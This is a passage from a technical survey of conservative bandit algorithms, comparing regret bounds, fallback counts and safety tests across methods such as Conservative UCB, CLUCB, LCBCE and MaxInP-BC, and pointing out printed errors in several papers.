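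These figures are useful for comparing baselines and tolerances but not for planning a real run, because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The regret bound that Yang and colleagues quote for UCB is about 8√(n · K · log n) for K arms and n rounds. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound raises C² from 5 to about 2,950 and the table's 167 baseline rounds to 98,000. The 11,500 fallbacks in the earlier illustration lie between the two, since the formula without constants underestimates the number of baseline rounds and the proven bound overestimates it.

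### The bound for Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues had already proved a bound for Conservative UCB. Let K again be the number of arms other than the baseline, Δᵢ the gap between the best arm and arm i, and L the value of the confidence function ψ at n. With high probability, the fallbacks add at most

2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) · [sum over the K arms of Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)]

to the regret. If the learner has to estimate μ₀, the 6 becomes a 7. For the least favourable means, the total regret is of the order

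√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first term is the regret UCB would have without a floor. The floor therefore adds to the regret rather than multiplying it, which was the paper's main theoretical result.

The bound's constants are loose. For the illustration with means of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the bound allows about 237,000 fallbacks in the first 15,000 rounds, which is 20 times the actual number.

The formula also overstates the added regret when the baseline is good. Wu and colleagues argue that the floor adds little regret when the baseline is close to the best arm and most other arms are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards the bad arms and loses little each time it falls back on the baseline. The argument is sound, but their bound does not fully reflect it. For the best arm, Δᵢ is zero, so its entry in the sum is Δ₀/Δ₀ = 1 however small Δ₀ is, and a term of 6L/(αμ₀) always remains.

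Their proof contains a tighter bound. Applying the same parabola to each arm separately, it shows that the best arm uses at most L/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) of the certified budget, which is also why that arm's use peaked near 101 in the earlier illustration. They drop the αμ₀ from the denominator when they combine several cases into one formula. For a gap of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1%, keeping it would cut the best arm's contribution from 1,200L to about 8L.

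The upper bound of Yang and colleagues keeps that term. With A for the number of arms, the total regret is at most of the order

√(An) + AΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

apart from logarithms. The second part is the extra regret from the parabola with C² = A. For rewards that depend linearly on known features, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) had already proved a cost that does not grow with time and shrinks as the baseline approaches the best choice.

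### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

Wu and colleagues show that, for the least favourable means, no algorithm can need far fewer fallbacks. For example, with a tolerance of 0.1%, a baseline mean of 0.5, four other arms and 10,000 rounds, the learner can lose at most 5 in total against the baseline. Suppose that either all four arms are worse than the baseline by 0.2, or one is better by 0.2 and the rest are worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling these cases apart takes more than 1/(4 · 0.2²) = 6.25 tries of each arm on average, or more than 25 in total. When all four arms are bad, 25 tries use up the entire allowance of 5. A learner that never falls below the floor therefore cannot test every arm well enough, and will sometimes miss the good one.

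Turned into a theorem, this argument says that for every algorithm that keeps the floor there are means for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2.

The theorem assumes that the run is long enough for the given tolerance and that the baseline's mean reward is not too close to 0 or 1. In the example, the term in the regret bound due to the floor is about 155 and the other term is about 28. The floor's term is the larger one only when the tolerance is below about 0.56%. More generally, the floor begins to dominate the worst-case regret when the tolerance falls to around 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so a tolerance of 1% matters much more in a run of a thousand rounds than in one of a million.

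The proof uses the floor only in the last round. Requiring it in every round, rather than only in the last, therefore increases worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors. In practice, the stricter requirement usually does increase regret, as it did in the simulation with Unbalanced MOSS.

Yang and colleagues reverse the parabola argument to obtain a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound. Each time a learner plays the baseline, it adds Δ₀ to its regret, so playing it very often leads to high regret. If the learner plays it rarely, it acts as an ordinary unconstrained algorithm in the other rounds, and every such algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √t on some problem. Its shortfall on that problem must reach the peak of a similar parabola, and covering the shortfall takes many baseline rounds, which contradicts the assumption that it plays the baseline rarely.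 The argument works for any problem with a known lower bound on ordinary regret, and they apply it to both bandits and MDPs. The theorem guarantees a hard problem for every algorithm that satisfies the reward floor but, as stated, does not guarantee one for every value of Δ₀.

The newer lower bound replaces the K/(αμ₀) in Wu and colleagues' bound with a smaller quantity, K/(αμ₀) multiplied by Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀). The two bounds agree up to a constant when this ratio is at least 0.9, or equivalently when Δ₀ is at least nine times αμ₀. With a baseline mean of 0.5, this requires a gap of at least 0.45 at a tolerance of 10% and at least 0.045 at 1%. The problems in the older proof all satisfy the condition when the floor's term is the larger one. The example above also satisfies it, since Δ₀ is 0.2 and αμ₀ is 0.0005. The older bound therefore applies to poor baselines, while the newer one also covers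 good baselines, for which the floor adds less regret.

### Saving first or saving as needed

BudgetFirst is the simplest way to meet the reward floor. The learner plays the baseline until it has saved enough budget to cover UCB's worst-case regret over the whole run, then switches to UCB. If that regret is C√n, the saving takes C√n/(αμ₀) rounds. Wu and colleagues introduced the method as a naive comparison, since its added regret grows with the length of the run and it can multiply the ordinary regret by a factor of up to 1/(αμ₀).

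Yang and colleagues point out that it saves far too much. Regret measures losses against the best arm, and late in a run most of it comes from rounds in which the learner earns well above the floor. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10%, a learner with a regret of 2,236 after a million exploring rounds would be almost 148,000 above the floor. The budget only has to cover the peak of the parabola, after 56 exploring rounds. (Their appendix prints the position of this peak upside down, as a number that grows with Δ₀.)

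The Budget-Exploration algorithm also saves reward before exploring, but it plays the baseline for only C²/(αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) rounds, four times the minimum from the parabola. This simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, the user has to supply Δ₀, which depends on the mean of the best arm, and the learner doesn't yet know which arm is best.

Overestimating the gap can be dangerous because the algorithm never checks the floor once it starts exploring. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the user believes the gap is 0.1 when it is really 0.001. The learner saves a budget of about 48, but the shortfall can reach 208. Underestimating the gap is safe, and a user who knows nothing about it can enter zero, though this may make the saving phase much longer.

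LCBCE, short for "Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration", does not need Δ₀. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm that can also give a lower bound on the mean of each of its choices. Suppose the learner has explored in m rounds and played the baseline in N₀ rounds. Let λ₁ to λₘ be the current lower bounds for its exploring rounds so far, and λₘ₊₁ the lower bound for the choice it would like to make next. It makes that choice if

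λ₁ + … + λₘ + λₘ₊₁ + αμ₀ · N₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀ · (m + 1),

and otherwise plays the baseline. The left side is the certified reward from exploring plus the budget from the baseline rounds, and the right side is the floor for the exploring rounds.

This test follows from the paper's derivation, but the printed pseudocode has α where 1 − α belongs and the wrong sign on the saved budget. A learner implemented as printed, with lower bounds that start at zero, will never leave the baseline, because every baseline round makes the test harder to pass.

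For bandits, the correct test is the Conservative UCB test with its terms rearranged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier algorithms for an unknown gap follow the same template. The improvement is in the analysis, which uses the parabola to count fallbacks and applies to any learner with suitable lower bounds. The reward the learner can certify lags behind the reward it has earned. If this lag is also about C√t, the parabola starts from 2C√t and its peak is four times as high. Not knowing the gap therefore increases the fallback count by a constant factor.

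The table below compares the methods for a run of a million rounds with C² = 5, a baseline mean of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, again ignoring logarithms. The extra regret is a tenth of each figure.

| Method | What the user must supply besides α and μ₀ | Baseline rounds at 10% | Baseline rounds at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetFirst | C and the length of the run | 44,700 | 447,000 |
| Budget-Exploration | C and Δ₀ | 667 | 9,520 |
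| Budget-Exploration with Δ₀ entered as 0 | C | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| LCBCE | Valid lower bounds | About 667 at most | About 9,520 at most |

LCBCE is the obvious choice of the three because it performs as well as the method that knows the gap, and it checks the reward floor throughout the run. Budget-Exploration is still useful when a company can change its system only once, since it switches from the baseline to the learner on a date fixed in advance.

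### Rewards that follow no fixed pattern

All these results assume that each arm has a fixed mean. In the adversarial setting of Wu and colleagues, only the baseline has a fixed reward, μ₀. An opponent who knows the learner's strategy may choose the other rewards, each between 0 and 1. The learner picks its arm at random, and the opponent cannot predict which arm it will pick.

Their method works with any standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. The algorithm chooses the arm whenever the total reward would still meet the floor if the next reward were zero, which is the test Du and colleagues also use. Otherwise, the learner plays the baseline. This guarantees that the floor is always met, but the proven bound on lost reward is higher, growing as 1/(αμ₀)² rather than the 1/(αμ₀) for arms with fixed means. Cutting the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by 100.

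The square comes from the parabola. Without fixed means, there is no dependable gap Δ₀ to make exploration gain reward faster, so the shortfall can reach C²/(4αμ₀), and covering it takes C²/(4(αμ₀)²) baseline rounds. With fixed means, a baseline round loses a lot of reward only if Δ₀ is large, and a large Δ₀ also reduces the number of baseline rounds. An opponent who can track the rewards can break this link, because the learner must play the baseline whenever the budget is too low, and the opponent can set the other arms' rewards to 1 in just those rounds.

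The full bound is too large to be informative for most real runs. With four other arms, a tolerance of 10%, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.0001, it exceeds the number of rounds until about round 300 million. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or proof could remove the square, or whether a floor inherently adds more regret when rewards are adversarial. They mention that another algorithm by Lattimore, Exp3-γ, has much lower regret, but it doesn't maintain the floor in every round.

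### Baselines that already try every arm

Newer work protects a baseline against adversarial rewards with a much lower limit on the total expected loss, which is a constant or a logarithm instead of a percentage. Researchers knew well before 2016 that this protection would add almost no loss if the learner saw the rewards of all arms in every round. But when a bandit learner's baseline is a single arm, Lattimore's 2015 result on the trade-off between arms shows that the learner cannot keep its loss against that arm constant while also learning to do nearly as well as the best of the others.

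Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, avoid this result by using a baseline that picks each arm with probability at least p, so playing the baseline also produces data about every arm. Their learner has an expected loss of at most 1 against the baseline over the whole run, and its regret against the best arm grows roughly as √n/p.

The learner mixes the baseline with an ordinary adversarial algorithm, whose weight in the mixture is tiny at first. In a 1,000-round run of rock-paper-scissors, where the baseline plays each move a third of the time, the weight starts at about 0.7%. Once the baseline trails the best arm by enough in estimated reward, the learner doubles the weight and restarts the algorithm, which begins a new phase. By then, the learner has gained enough on the baseline to offset the increase in how much it could lose in the next phase. After three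 phases it is at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 ahead by its own estimates, and it can lose at most 8 in the fourth. The estimates are right on average, so the expected loss relative to the baseline never exceeds 1.

The motivation comes from zero-sum games, where a player who follows the equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the game is symmetric, but may fail to profit from a weak opponent. Müller and colleagues used the equilibrium strategy as the baseline in simulations of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Over 1,000 rounds, their learner lost no money to the equilibrium strategy or to a standard learning algorithm. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the learner began cautiously and then won money nearly as fast as possible, while the equilibrium strategy won nothing extra.

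The upper bound on regret includes a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability the baseline gives its rarest arm. If p is 1%, this factor makes the bound 100 times larger. Müller and colleagues prove that some dependence on p is unavoidable, because worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as √(n/p). At the same p, the lower bound is still ten times larger than it would be without the dependence on p.

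*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* extends the method to semi-bandits, in which the learner chooses a set of arms in each round and sees the result of each one. The arms might be the links that make up a route through a network or the items on a page of recommendations. The baseline has to include every arm some of the time, which is a much weaker requirement than trying every combination, because a few routes may cover all the links in a network with millions of possible routes.

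The algorithm, DUET, adds a second test to the doubling scheme. If its learning component has more regret than the current phase allows, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a small weight, so it does not need to know the length of the run in advance. Its expected loss against the baseline stays logarithmic. Its regret against the best choice grows roughly with the square root of time under adversarial rewards, but only as a power of the logarithm of time if the rewards have fixed means and a single best choice.

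The paper also quantifies the problem with a single-arm baseline. Suppose a learner never loses more than B in expectation against such a baseline when the other arm is worse. If the other arm is worse by a small amount ε, the learner can try it at most B/ε times. Recognising a difference of that size takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, so for small enough ε the learner cannot tell whether the arm is slightly better or slightly worse. The theorem shows that, over n rounds, either B is at least √n/30 or the learner has a regret of at least n/(330B) on some problem. With B = 10 and 100 million rounds, that regret is at least about 30,000. The result does not apply to a percentage floor, because the permitted loss then grows in proportion to n.

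Zonlex could combine the two kinds of limit by using part of its tolerance for a randomised baseline. This baseline could show the existing page to 96% of visitors and each of four alternatives to 1%. Even if the alternatives earn nothing, it earns 0.48 a round when the page earns 0.5, which is above the floor of 0.45. By the bound for DUET, the learner's expected total would then meet the original 10% floor at any fixed round from about round 1,470 onwards, even with adversarial rewards. The regret would include the factor for p but no longer a separate term of 1/(αμ₀)².

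That does not answer the question Wu and colleagues posed. Their floor applies to the rewards actually received, in every round including the first, and their baseline is a single arm. DUET's guarantee holds only on average over possible runs. The method of Müller and colleagues has the same limitation and also needs the length of the run in advance. The bound on DUET's regret is no more practical than the older one, because it contains a cubed logarithmic term that comes to about 30,000 after a million rounds in the Zonlex example. Neither paper shows whether a learner with a single-arm baseline and a strict running floor must incur the squared term in its regret.

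## Contexts, learned reward models and uncertain baselines

Conservative UCB learns about each arm separately, so it has to try every new landing page to estimate what it earns. But pages often have parts in common. Suppose a plain page earns 0.4 a visit, and a photo and a discount each add 0.1. A learner that has tried the plain page, the page with a photo and the page with a discount can predict 0.6 for a page with both without showing it. With ten elements, Zonlex has 1,024 possible pages but only eleven numbers to estimate, one for the plain page and one for each element.

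In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of d numbers, its features φ, and its mean reward is the weighted sum θ·φ, where the learner does not know the weights θ. If the features also describe the visitor, the problem is a contextual bandit, and the best arm may differ from one visitor to the next. The baseline is a policy that picks an arm for each visitor. The floor requires the learner's total reward to be at least (1 − α) times what this policy would have earned on average from the same visitors.

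### One worst case for the whole total

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* introduces CLUCB (conservative linear UCB) for a learner that knows the baseline's mean reward for every visitor. Each round has five steps.

1. The learner estimates the weights by least squares from its exploring rounds, with a small penalty λ on large weights. Call the estimate θ̂.
2. It forms a confidence set of all weights θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where V is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the exploring rounds. This set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions where the learner has much data and long in the others.
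3. It finds the optimistic choice, the arm with the highest reward under any weights in the set.
4. It adds this arm's features to those of all its earlier exploring rounds. If z is the sum, the lowest total reward that any weights in the set allow is θ̂·z − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).
5. To this worst-case total it adds the baseline's known means from past fallbacks. If the result is at least 1 − α times the baseline's total over all rounds, including the current one, it plays the optimistic choice. Otherwise it falls back to the baseline.

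The size of the ellipsoid depends on

β = σ√(d · log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + B√λ,

where m is the number of exploring rounds, σ is the noise scale, and D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. With this β, the set contains the true weights in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, and the floor then holds in every round too.

Conservative UCB computes a separate lower bound for each arm, which allows for the possibility that every arm is overestimated at once. In CLUCB, one set of weights has to fit all the pages, so photos can't count as worthless on one page and valuable on another.

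The algorithm does not update the ellipsoid after fallback rounds, mainly to keep the proof simple. Data from these rounds would add little anyway when the learner already knows the baseline's means. Those means give information only about the combinations of features that the baseline uses. For example, a company that has always shown a photo on its pages knows what the pages earn but not how much the photo contributes.

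The number of fallbacks follows from the same parabola as in the general argument about the cost of a floor. Let r be the baseline's lowest mean in any round and Δ the smallest baseline gap. The last step of the proof then limits the fallbacks to

1 + 114 · d² · (B√λ + σ)² · ℓ² / (αr · (Δ + αr)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of 64d(B√λ + σ)D/(√(λδ) · (Δ + αr)). The theorem as printed omits the factor αr from the denominator, which makes the bound look far smaller than the one the proof supports. The limit depends neither on the length of the run nor on the number of arms, which may even be infinite.

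This limit is constant but can be very large. With four features, σ, λ, B and D all equal to 1, δ = 0.001, a baseline mean of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10%, it is about 131 million fallbacks.

The paper's simulation gives a better idea of typical behaviour. It used 100 arms with four features each, drawn at random so that every mean reward was positive. The baseline was the tenth-best arm, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB began by playing the baseline, for a shorter time at higher tolerances, and its regret per round then approached that of unconstrained linear UCB. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the floor at any tolerance, while linear UCB broke it in many rounds, especially at low tolerances. The theorem requires mean rewards below 1, which the random draw did not ensure, so the simulation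 does not test the algorithm under the theorem's exact conditions.

### A tighter total and a wider choice

The factor β grows with √d because the ellipsoid has to cover all the weights at once. But to check past rounds, the learner needs only their total reward. The improved test of Garcelon and colleagues adds up the rewards received and subtracts one allowance for luck, so it helps more as the number of features grows. With 1,000 exploring rounds and the values of σ, λ, B, D and δ from above, CLUCB subtracts up to about 267 from the estimated total with four features and up to about 1,210 with 100. The improved test subtracts about 223 in both cases.

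The learner still needs the ellipsoid to bound the arm it is about to play, so the number of features stays in the regret bound, and Garcelon and colleagues could prove only a better constant. They also apply their rule of picking the most optimistic arm that passes the test, and call the combined algorithm CLUCB2. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* uses the same name for its unknown-baseline version, which is what CLUCB2 means below.

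In their linear experiment, with 30 arms, 100 features and the sixth-best arm as the baseline, the combined algorithm reduced regret by 38% compared with CLUCB on the least favourable of 70 random problems. The new choice of arm alone achieved this reduction, although the calculation above suggests that the tighter total should matter most with so many features. On average over the problems, the two changes contributed much as they had in the experiment without features. In another set of linear problems, with the third-best arm as the baseline, the learner played an arm that was neither the optimistic choice nor the baseline in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have played the baseline in those rounds and learned nothing.

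Garcelon and colleagues also used Jester, a dataset of users' joke ratings. The learner had to learn a new user's taste among 40 jokes, each with 35 features, while staying within 1% of the tenth-best joke. Averaged over 100 users, its regret was less than half that of CLUCB. The noise was artificial, so only the users' tastes came from real data.

Another proposal is to check the floor only at fixed checkpoints, for example when a manager reviews the figures every few days. Before trying an arm, the learner checks whether it could still meet the floor at the next checkpoint by playing the baseline afterwards. With a baseline mean of 0.5, a tolerance of 10% and a checkpoint every 100 rounds, it can try an arm with zero reward in each of the first ten rounds and recover in the next 90. If the floor applied at every round, it could not try that arm until round 10.

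If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the part of the regret bound due to the floor disappears. On the Jester data, regret approached that of the unconstrained learner as the interval between checkpoints grew to 12% of the run. The learner has to know a minimum interval, or at least the distribution of the intervals. If a manager may check performance at any time, the learner has to meet the floor in every round.

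### When the baseline's rewards are unknown

CLUCB2 drops the assumption that the learner knows what the baseline earns. It rearranges the floor so that each uncertain quantity appears once. Fallback rounds add α times the baseline's reward to the budget, as before, and in exploring rounds the learner's own reward has to cover 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. The test is therefore

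lowest total of the exploring rounds + α · lowest total of the fallback rounds ≥ (1 − α) · highest baseline total for the exploring rounds.

The totals on the left use the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid, and the total on the right uses the most favourable. Both totals for exploring rounds include the round the learner is about to play. If the learner knows a minimum reward for the baseline, it can use that minimum for the fallback rounds when doing so gives a higher figure.

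Fallback rounds now provide information, so CLUCB2 uses them to update the ellipsoid. The regret still grows at the same rate over time, but the factor 1/(αr(αr + Δ)) in the part due to the floor becomes 1/(αr)². For a baseline mean of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, that part of the bound becomes three times as large at a tolerance of 10% and 21 times as large at 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The increase may come partly from the proof, since the paper gives no matching lower bound.

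### Counting the same error twice

The test in CLUCB2 combines two worst cases that cannot both be true. For example, if the learner is unsure of the amount that every page earns regardless of its design, the test uses a low estimate of that amount for the learner's own pages and a high estimate for the baseline page.

Cheng shows the effect with a candidate that is identical to the baseline. If the confidence bounds for their common mean are 0.4 and 0.6 and the tolerance is 10%, bounding the two separately gives 0.4 − 0.9 · 0.6 = −0.14, so the candidate seems to use up budget. But it actually adds a tenth of its mean to the budget, which is at least 0.04. The method's error of 0.18 would stop a learner with an empty budget from playing a copy of its baseline.

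Cheng's remedy is to subtract before bounding. With x for the candidate's features and b for the baseline's, the learner forms the contrast z = x − (1 − α)b. The change in the budget from playing the candidate is θ·z, and its lower bound is

θ̂·z − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

Features that the two arms share nearly cancel in z, so uncertainty about their weights contributes little. The contrast test is never stricter than the separate test on the same data, because the uncertainty of a difference is at most the sum of the two uncertainties. It can still lead to worse results in an unlucky run, because the choice of test can change which arms the learner plays and therefore what data it collects.

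Cheng's simulations used a baseline with a mean of 1 and 32 new candidates per round. All shared the baseline's first feature and differed in four others. In the main comparison, the candidates' means lay between 0.91 and 1.09, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tolerance was 5%. Each run began with 20 earlier observations, either of varied arms or of the baseline only, followed by 200 rounds of learning. The earlier data improved the estimates but added nothing to the budget. The table gives averages over 256 runs.

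| Test | Fallbacks, varied history | Gain over baseline, varied history | Fallbacks, baseline-only history | Gain over baseline, baseline-only history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, fixed at time of play | 88.2% | 0.84% | 94.1% | 0.07% |
| Contrast, fixed at time of play | 19.4% | 5.57% | 91.8% | 0.11% |
| Contrast, past rounds revalued | 0.5% | 6.06% | 12.1% | 1.90% |
| Separate bounds on revalued totals, as in CLUCB2 | 81.6% | 1.24% | 83.8% | 0.25% |
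| No floor | 0% | 6.13% | 0% | 2.72% |

Under these formulas, the contrast test's advantage depends heavily on the history. With a varied history spread evenly over the features, the separate test initially subtracts about 0.90 for uncertainty from a typical candidate, while the contrast test subtracts about 0.14. With a baseline-only history, the separate test subtracts about 1.09 and the contrast test about 0.70, because most of the uncertainty is about features the baseline lacks, and comparing with the baseline cannot cancel it. The learner has to try the candidates to learn about those features, so revaluing its early tries matters most here. It revalues them by applying the contrast to the whole total, as CLUCB does with rewards.

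No version with a floor fell below it in any of the 36 settings that Cheng tried. In the main comparison, the learner without a floor fell below it in 16.4% of the runs with a baseline-only history. With no failures in 256 runs, a version with a floor could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.16% in any one setting, at 95% confidence.

The advantage also depends on the noise. With a wider range of candidates, a baseline-only history and a noise level of 0.3, the full method earned 19.8% more than the baseline. A learner that also chose the most optimistic candidate that passed, but used the CLUCB2 test, earned 6.5% more than the baseline. At a noise level of 0.1, the gains were 31.1% and 29.7%, respectively. The method therefore helps most when data are scarce or noisy, which is also when a company would most want a guaranteed minimum level of performance.

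These numbers come from a single-author preprint, and Cheng used ChatGPT to help with the analysis and code. In the simulations, the rewards were exactly linear, the learner was given the noise level, and there were no drifting weights or real customers. The comparison with CLUCB2 is indirect because Cheng adapted its test instead of running the published algorithm. But the algebra behind the contrast does not depend on the simulations, and a user of CLUCB2 could adopt it without new data.

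### Reward models that are not linear

A weighted sum is a poor model for many real choices. For example, a discount may attract new visitors but annoy regular ones. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) allows any type of prediction model, including a neural network. It replaces the confidence set with a guarantee on the model's total prediction error. The model updates its predictions after each exploring round, and its total squared error may exceed that of the best function in a chosen class by at most R. This class must contain the true reward function.

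They work with costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost may be at most 1 + α times the baseline's. This changes how much loss a given tolerance permits. If a reward is 1 minus a cost and the baseline has a cost of 0.1, a 10% tolerance on cost permits an average loss of 0.01 a round. The same tolerance on its reward of 0.9 would permit 0.09.

Without confidence bounds there is no optimistic choice, so the learner draws its arm at random and favours low predicted costs. If the best of K arms has a predicted cost of ŷ*, an arm with predicted cost ŷ gets the probability

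1/(K + γ(ŷ − ŷ*)),

and the best arm gets the rest. For four arms with predicted costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and γ = 100, the probabilities are about 87%, 7%, 4% and 2%. The number γ rises with the number of exploring rounds, so the learner experiments less as its predictions improve.

Before playing the arm, the learner adds up the predicted costs of its exploring rounds, including the new one, and the baseline's known costs in the fallback rounds. It then adds a safety margin of

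16√(m · (R + log(4/δ))),

where m is again the number of earlier exploring rounds. If the result is at most 1 + α times the baseline's total cost, it plays the arm. Deb and colleagues considered using the observed costs instead of the predictions, as Garcelon and colleagues do with rewards, but could not then limit the number of fallbacks. With predictions, the number is at most of the order

K(R + log(8/δ))/(αy(Δ + αy)),

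where y is the baseline's lowest cost. This is the familiar formula again, but R may grow over time, so fallbacks need not stop. For their neural network R grows only with the logarithm of time. A second algorithm, which measures prediction error differently, has a regret bound that depends on the total cost of the best policy instead of the number of rounds. It is much lower when the best policy costs almost nothing.

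Deb and colleagues turned six classification datasets into bandit problems. Each class was an arm, with a cost of 0.01 if correct and 1 if wrong, and the baseline always chose the same class. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear learner. At the tolerances tried, from 2% to 10%, they stayed within the limit, while the same algorithms without a safety test exceeded it in some rounds.

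These results barely test the proven guarantee. Suppose the baseline has a cost of 0.5 per round, the tolerance is 10%, δ is 0.05 and R is 1, the smallest value the theorem allows. After exploring once, the learner then needs about 740 baseline rounds before the margin allows it to explore again. Even if every later exploring round found the right class, it would need roughly 12,700 baseline rounds in total. The experiments probably used a much smaller margin than the proven one, since they reached low regret within 5,000 rounds. The theory also requires a network width on the order of the fifth power of the number of rounds, about 3 × 10¹⁸ here, whereas the experiments used networks of width 100.

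The version for an unknown baseline replaces the baseline's costs with unbiased estimates and widens the margin. It needs an estimate in every round, including those in which the learner plays another arm. A bandit learner does not normally see the baseline's cost in those rounds, so the user has to obtain the estimates another way, such as from a separate group of visitors.

### Learning from preferences

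Sometimes the learner sees no rewards at all, only which of two items a visitor prefers. Developers use the same kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* gives each item x a hidden utility f(x) and assumes that x beats y with probability

1/(1 + e^(f(y) − f(x))).

An item's score is its probability of beating the best item on offer. The best item scores 0.5, an item whose utility is lower by 1 scores about 0.27, and one whose utility is lower by 2 scores about 0.12. The floor applies to the running total of the better item's score from each pair.

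CLUCB's test can fail badly here if used unchanged, because comparisons show differences in utility but not its absolute level. The paper proves this for a tolerance of 10% and items whose utility is 0.5 plus a variable part of at most 0.225. The test fails even though the learner knows the baseline's exact utility in each round. The constant 0.5 cancels in every comparison, so however many comparisons the learner makes, its confidence set still contains weights for which the constant is zero. Under those weights, an exploring round has a utility of at most 0.225, while the floor rises by at least 0.45 per round. The learner must therefore fall back to the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs, and its regret grows linearly with time.

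The failure is needless in this example because the baseline is always the worse of the two items available, so any pair would have met the floor. The proven growth in regret is small, about 0.0014 a round, but it continues indefinitely. This result applies only to the unchanged test. If the learner subtracts the baseline's features from each candidate's before taking the worst case, and then adds the baseline's known utility, the constant cancels and the problem disappears. This fix is close to Cheng's remedy for double counting.

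For linear utilities, the paper's own algorithm, MaxInP-BC, avoids absolute levels altogether. It keeps every item that might still be the best and proposes the pair whose difference is most uncertain. From the size of this uncertainty it computes a number c, which limits how far any of the remaining items can be below the best. The better item of the pair then has a score of at least 0.5 − c/4. If s is the baseline's score, the learner shows the pair when

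budget + 0.5 − c/4 − (1 − α)s ≥ 0.

Since no score exceeds 0.5, a pair always passes when c is at most 2α. At a tolerance of 5%, any pair with a utility gap of at most 0.1 therefore passes.

If the test fails, MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline with the remaining item that makes the comparison most informative. Pairing the baseline with itself would also be safe, but the algorithm would learn nothing from the result. Any partner is allowed because only the better item counts towards the floor. Learning therefore continues during fallbacks, which helps limit their total number to a constant. However, a visitor may see a bad item next to the trusted one, and the pair would still meet the floor.

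In the main experiment, MaxInP-BC chose among 50 items with ten features over 10,000 rounds. The tolerance was 5%, so its running score had to stay at or above 95% of the baseline's. The unconstrained learner's score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds, while MaxInP-BC's never fell below 99.1%. MaxInP-BC had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner, and always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

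A related algorithm for general utilities uses a prediction model and random choice, much like Deb and colleagues' algorithm. At a tolerance of 2%, its running score never fell below 101.4% of the baseline's, well above the 98% floor, but its regret was 2.69 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. It may therefore have been more cautious than necessary.

Both sets of figures are averages over 50 runs, so individual runs may have fallen lower. The experimenters also tuned the algorithms on separate runs. MaxInP-BC used confidence bounds a twentieth as wide as the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee the safety observed in these runs.

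### Adding new items to a trusted list

Pairing the baseline with a new item is the smallest case of interleaving, which mixes new items into a trusted list. Garcelon and colleagues cite *Conservative Exploration Using Interleaving* (Katariya et al., 2019) as the extension of conservative bandits to learners that choose several items at once. If the items' rewards add up and ten trusted items each earn the same, replacing one loses at most a tenth of the list's reward, even if the new item earns nothing. The learner can then explore from the first round without first building up a budget. However, this works only if the items do not affect one another, and one bad recommendation may well put a visitor off the other nine.

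## When every single choice must be acceptable

In the algorithms so far, reward from good rounds offsets losses in bad ones. Under a stage-wise limit, surplus reward from earlier rounds doesn't help, because each choice has to meet the limit by itself. With a baseline mean of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, that limit is again 0.45.

If the arms are unrelated, the learner can never try a new one. Before the first try, it knows only that the arm's mean lies between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on that mean is 0. It may not play the arm until the bound reaches 0.45, but only playing the arm can raise the bound. So the learner stays with the baseline, and its regret grows by the baseline gap in every round. Khezeli and Bitar point out that without knowing a safe baseline, a learner cannot even guarantee that it will meet an arbitrary limit.

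Choosing at random between the baseline and an untried arm does not help, because the limit applies to the arm the learner actually plays. A learner that plays an untried arm with probability 10% and the baseline otherwise has a mean of at least 0.45 averaged over the random choice, but in a clinic one patient in ten would still receive an untested drug.

### Small steps from a safe option

The learner can make progress if the reward of one option reveals something about others. Suppose a clinic's standard drug has a mean effect of 0.5, a new drug has an unknown mean effect m between 0 and 1, and the effect of a mixture is the weighted average of the two. A mixture with 10% of the new drug has an effect of at least 0.45, even if the new drug is useless, so the clinic can give it to every patient.

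The mixture shows only a tenth of the difference between the drugs, against the same noise. Estimating m to a given precision therefore takes 100 times as many patients as giving the new drug alone. However, as the lower bound on m rises, the clinic may use more of the new drug. With a lower bound of m₁, its share ρ has to satisfy

(1 − ρ) · 0.5 + ρ · m₁ ≥ 0.45.

This permits a share of 20% once the lower bound reaches 0.25, 50% at 0.4 and 100% at 0.45. The certified set contains the options that the learner has shown to meet the limit, and it grows as the learner collects data.

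The next table assumes m is 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, every average equals its true mean, and the lower bound is two standard errors below the estimate.

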